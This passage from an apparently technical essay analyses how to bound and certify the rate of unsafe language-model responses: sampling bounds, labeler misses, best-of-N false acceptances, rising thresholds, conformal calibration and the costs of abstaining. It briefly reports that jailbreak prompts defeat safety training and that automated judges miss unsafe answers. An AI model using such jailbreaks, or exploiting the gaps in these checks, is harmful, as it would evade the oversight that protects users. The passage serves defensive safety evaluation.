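The simplest direct test is to draw new prompts from those that users send, generate one response to each, and have people judge whether it is acceptable. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent responses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

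$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 3,000 responses fails, the test supports an upper bound of 0.0998% on the failure rate. One failure would raise the bound to 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%. At 40 seconds per verdict, labeling would take about 33 hours. Unlike a limit on average cost, this test doesn't depend on a cost model or let very safe responses offset unsafe ones.

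A failure rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 failures in a million responses. The bound also doesn't measure how severe those failures are. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the developer would need 30,000 responses with no failures.

The bound also assumes that the results are independent. If the 3,000 responses consist of ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and all ten answers to a prompt always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 300 independent results and the bound rises to 1%.

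The bound applies to failures that labelers notice. If they miss some unsafe responses at random, the true rate can be higher:

| Unsafe responses that labelers miss | Upper bound on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| 28% | 0.14% |
| 51% | 0.20% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

The middle two figures are miss rates from the experiments with cancerous blood cells, so the rates for language-model responses could be quite different. Labelers agreed on safety only about two thirds of the time in Safe RLHF, which suggests that missed harms are common. Random misses weaken the bound only moderately, but if labelers miss every case of one kind, such as a wrong dose that only a pharmacist would recognize, the test gives no bound on failures of that kind, however many responses they read.

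Using a cost model as the judge can make the bound meaningless. In Pandit and colleagues' test, experts found that 9.2% of the Safe RLHF responses passed by the label-only cost model were unsafe. At that rate, 3,000 passed responses would include about 275 unsafe ones. Safe RLHF's final cost model, which misclassified about 14% of test responses, is also far too inaccurate to verify a rate of 0.1%. A cost model can help people find suspicious responses, but people with the right expertise have to check a random sample of the responses it passes.

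The other weakness is new prompts. Pandit and colleagues tried 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Their cost model scored 98 of Safe RLHF's 120 responses (82%) as unsafe. Dai and colleagues' labelers had found 2.45% unsafe on Dai and colleagues' own prompts. The judges were different, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. At an 82% failure rate, if one prompt in 800 were a jailbreak, the model would fail on about 0.1% of all prompts, even if it never failed on anything else. A test set without jailbreaks would miss these failures.

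The held-out safety test has the same weakness, since its guarantee depends on the mix of prompts staying the same after release. Chittepu and colleagues give a similar warning about choosing the multiplier on a small set of prompts. Developers can test ordinary prompts and known attacks separately, so that thousands of easy questions don't hide failures on the hard ones. They can also keep labeling random samples after release to catch changes in what users ask. But attackers look for prompts on which the model fails, so a random sample of past prompts can't bound how often future attacks will succeed.

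## Choosing among candidates when none may be acceptable

A model trained under a safety constraint still writes some unacceptable responses, so developers can add a check when the model answers. Best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses, can't serve as that check if the reward model learned only from comparisons, because one response always scores highest, even when none is acceptable. Given responses A, B, C and D, the system returns A in both world 1 and world 2, although A is unacceptable in world 2.

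Turning such a model's scores into probabilities doesn't solve the problem. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) applied the sigmoid function to the scores of a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The resulting probabilities put the chance that an answer was correct at 90% when the true rate was 47%.

In a reward model trained with an outside option, zero marks the threshold of acceptability, so the system can withhold its answer when no candidate scores above zero. But the scores are estimates, and the more candidates the system scores, the more likely it is that an unacceptable one will score above zero by mistake.

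### More candidates, more mistakes

Suppose every candidate is unacceptable and the reward model wrongly scores 2% of such candidates above zero. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N candidates passes is $1-0.98^N$:

| Candidates | Chance that a bad one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 32 | 48% |
| 100 | 87% |

Assuming independent errors is pessimistic here. If the 32 candidates consisted of four answers, each paraphrased eight ways, and the reward model gave all paraphrases of an answer the same score, the chance would be 8%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore includes correlated errors in its model of how many candidates to generate.

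Most prompts have some acceptable candidates, but Rho and Lee argue that false acceptances still increase with the number of candidates, N, when acceptable ones are rare. Adding a bad candidate either leaves the winner in place or replaces it with a bad one, and on a hard prompt nearly every new candidate is bad. On an easier prompt, false acceptances can fall as N grows, because a good candidate is likely to be in the pool and win.

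When a filter only passes or fails candidates, the share of passing candidates that are bad depends on how many acceptable candidates the prompt yields. Suppose the filter passes 2% of bad candidates and 90% of acceptable ones. If 20% of the candidates are acceptable, 8% of those that pass are bad. If only 1% are acceptable, 69% of those that pass are bad, and generating more candidates doesn't change that share. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes this as a permanent ceiling on precision. Wrongly failing acceptable candidates is less serious, because the system can make up for it by generating more.

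An answer that passes only after many failures is therefore suspect. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, 16% of the candidates that pass on the first attempt are bad, compared with 61% of those that first pass on the 21st. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern when human experts rechecked mathematics answers that had passed an automatic check. AI judges underestimated how many of these answers were wrong.

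Best-of-N can still improve answers on average. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends only on how good the highest-scoring candidates really are. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the score distribution, so a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to their quality. If scoring errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, adding candidates keeps raising the winner's average quality. If very large errors are common enough, that average eventually falls back to the quality of a random candidate. Gui and colleagues found such declines only rarely in real sets of candidates, and only in code generation.

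False acceptances can rise even as average quality improves, and they may matter more than the average. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculated how many attempts are worthwhile if a false acceptance does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For all four models tested, the best number of attempts was five or fewer, even ignoring the expense of generating answers.

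### Rho and Lee's experiment

Rho and Lee tested a threshold that rises with N. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a language model with 270 million parameters, to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier, instead of human labelers, scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and a score above zero counted as acceptable. To simulate a labeler's choice, Rho and Lee added Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and to the zero score of an outside option, then recorded whichever was highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

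On a reported 1,000 test prompts, ordinary best-of-N with a threshold of zero produced 104 false acceptances at N = 1 and 210 at N = 32, although the mean true score of the chosen continuations improved. A second method generated up to 32 candidates in two batches. If the best of the first 16 had an estimated reward above 0.599, the system returned it. Otherwise it generated 16 more and returned the best of all 32 only if its estimated reward was above 0.748. This method cut false acceptances to 63, while the mean true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

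The higher thresholds reduced false acceptances. Two batches with a threshold of zero produced 225 false acceptances, though they cut the average running time by 22%.

| Outcome | 32 candidates, threshold of zero | Two batches, rising threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answer returned | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable answer returned | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable answer withheld | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable answer withheld | 177 | 336 |

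Each column adds up to 2,000, not 1,000, and Rho and Lee don't explain why. Either way, false acceptances fell 70% partly because the system answered less often. Among the answers it returned, the unacceptable share fell by roughly half, from 12% to 5.6%. For each false acceptance it avoided, the system withheld about three more acceptable answers. The small fall in the mean score doesn't reflect this loss, because that average probably includes the withheld answers. An average over only the returned answers should have risen.

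The experiment also tested the reward model under ideal conditions. The simulated labelers had exactly the kind of noise the model assumes, and they never drifted, got tired or overlooked a hidden fault. A negative film review is also much easier to recognize than a dangerous dose. The results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they provide no evidence about people's safety judgments.

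### How the threshold rises with N

Rho and Lee's rule keeps the chance that anything passes on a hard prompt the same for every N. Let $F(r)$ be the share of candidates on hard prompts with an estimated reward of $r$ or less. A single candidate fails the zero threshold with probability $F(0)$. The best of N independent candidates scores $r$ or less with probability $F(r)^N$, so the rule chooses the threshold $\tau_N$ that satisfies

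$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tau_N=F^{-1}\big(F(0)^{1/N}\big).$$

If 2% of bad candidates score above zero, then $F(0)=0.98$ and $F(\tau_{32})=0.98^{1/32}\approx0.99937$. Only about one bad candidate in 1,600 scores above $\tau_{32}$, which brings the chance that any of 32 passes back to 2%. Because so few scores exceed this threshold, estimating it accurately takes many thousands of scored candidates.

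The rule assumes a single check, but Rho and Lee check after each batch. With two batches, the chance that nothing passes is $F(0)^{1+1/2}$, so a bad candidate passes 3% of the time instead of 2%. With eight batches of four, a bad candidate passes 5.3% of the time.

The choice of hard prompts is a bigger weakness. Rho and Lee generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and used a statistical test to find prompts on which fewer than 5% of responses would score above zero. At their significance level of 1%, a prompt qualifies only if at most one of its 150 responses scores above zero. But the reward model itself provides the scores. If it wrongly gives positive scores to many bad answers to a prompt, that prompt doesn't count as hard, and the calibration leaves out the errors it should guard against.

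On prompts that qualify as hard, the rule should let a candidate through at most about 1% of the time, even with two checks. In the experiment, 16% of the unacceptable winners got through. If the rule worked as designed, most of those that got through must have come from prompts that wouldn't have qualified as hard.

### Calibrating on labeled answers

A developer can avoid modeling these errors by running the whole system on a set of prompts, including the choice among N candidates, and asking people to judge the winners. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that can use such labels:

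1. Fix a list of K possible thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each threshold, count the answers that pass and how many of them are unacceptable.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true failure rate among passing answers, allowing each bound a $\delta/K$ chance of being too low.
4. Use the most permissive threshold whose bound is at or below the target rate α. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

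With probability at least 1 − δ, any threshold the procedure returns keeps the failure rate among answered prompts at or below α. This guarantee requires the labeled prompts to be a random sample of the same mix the system will face later, but it holds even if the reward model is inaccurate or the candidates' errors are correlated. Since people judge the winner of N candidates, the labels already include the effect of N, but a developer who changes N or the language model needs new labels.

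With a 1% target and 95% confidence, dividing δ among 20 thresholds raises the number of answers that must pass without a failure from about 300 to 597. Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm skips this correction and tests every score in the data as a threshold at the full δ, which their proof doesn't cover. Developers are better off following the version in the theorem.

Strict error targets often cannot be certified. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) used a similar test and repeated the calibration 20 times. It certified an error rate of 1.5% in half of the repeats and 1% in a quarter, but never 0.5%.

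### Tests with human labels

The best evidence that calibrated abstention works with human judgments comes from comparisons, not acceptability labels. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had language models predict which of two responses most people would prefer. A cheap model judged first and passed the pair to a stronger one if its confidence was too low. If the strongest model was also unsure, the system gave no verdict. They set the confidence thresholds with 500 human labels, testing from the strictest threshold downward and stopping at the first failure, so they didn't need to correct for testing multiple thresholds.

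The calibrated system was set to agree with people on 90% of the summary pairs it judged, with a 10% risk of missing that target. It judged 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Taking GPT-4's stated confidence at face value covered 89.6% of pairs but met the target in only 42% of splits. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the calibrated system judged 63.2% of pairs at a target of 85%. People also disagreed more often about the pairs it declined to judge, so it was abstaining on harder cases.

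*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) used human labels of harm. Its method is conformal, meaning that it sets thresholds from labeled data without assuming a particular distribution of errors. The paper tested the method on 3,552 pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset in which the more helpful response was also the more harmful. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, and the system returned the higher-scoring response if its lead reached a calibrated margin. Otherwise, a "guardian" chose the less harmful response.

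The method kept the average loss within every budget tested, from 0.1 to 0.6. In this setup, a budget of 0.1 allows the more harmful response to be chosen in up to one in ten of these difficult cases. The guardian used the human harm labels directly, so it made no mistakes, whereas a real guardian would. The loss also measures harm only relative to the other response in the pair. If both are dangerous, choosing the less dangerous one counts as a success, so the guarantee does not ensure that the chosen response is safe.

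*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) aims to limit how toxic people would rate a model's worst outputs, but its experiment used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters. None of these studies calibrates a best-of-N system on human judgments of acceptability.

The guarantees can also fail when prompts change. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another whose error rate was above the target. The system missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Jung and colleagues' method kept its guarantee when the new responses came from models absent from the calibration data, but the conversations came from the same site.

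Poor labels also weaken the guarantee, as *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) points out for database queries that an automatic check had marked correct. A lenient check makes a system look safer than it is, while a strict one makes it withhold too much. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), an AI judge called 44% of 120 clinical answers unsafe, whereas the majority of physicians called only 6.7% unsafe. Withholding every answer the judge flagged would have stopped all eight unsafe answers, along with about 45 acceptable ones.

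### What withholding costs

Even with a perfect reward model, a system must withhold many answers if the language model often fails. If a share π of the winning candidates is acceptable, the system can answer at most π/(1 − α) of prompts while keeping the failure rate among the answers it gives at or below α. With a 1% limit on failures, it must withhold at least 9% of its answers if 90% are acceptable, and 39% if 60% are. In Kotte's tests on factual questions, models were wrong 62% of the time on average, so meeting a 10% limit would have required withholding at least 58% of answers.

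Filtering by real scores also withholds good answers. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) looked at exam questions on which several AI models had agreed on an answer. A conformal rule stopped 81.9% of the wrong answers but also 31.9% of the correct ones. A simple fixed threshold of 0.95 did about equally well, stopping 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the correct ones. A developer can use calibration to estimate the error rate, but it doesn't make a score better at separating good answers from bad ones.

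Flagging the doubtful part of an answer can preserve more useful content than withholding the whole answer. *CARE* (2026) found that rules for withholding entire medical summaries rejected 28–84% of them, including many without errors. Flagging individual sentences kept the draft and marked only 8–24% of sentences. Flagging suits a clinician who will check the summary, but a patient asking about ibuprofen may not be able to judge a flagged sentence.

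The guarantee covers only the prompts that the system answers. Rho and Lee suggest sending the rest to a human agent. If the system answers 60% of prompts with a 1% failure rate and people handle the others with a 5% failure rate, the overall rate is 2.6%. Stricter standards also increase the share of prompts that go to the fallback. When Overman and Bayati cut the allowed loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 25 percentage points to 5, the share of questions sent to a stronger model rose from 28% to 79%.

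If the fallback is a fixed message, such as a referral to a pharmacist, labelers can judge it in advance. But a user who receives that message may ask again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of returning an unacceptable answer, ten attempts have an 18% chance of returning at least one. Repeated attempts increase N just as extra candidates do, so the system should count them when it sets the threshold.
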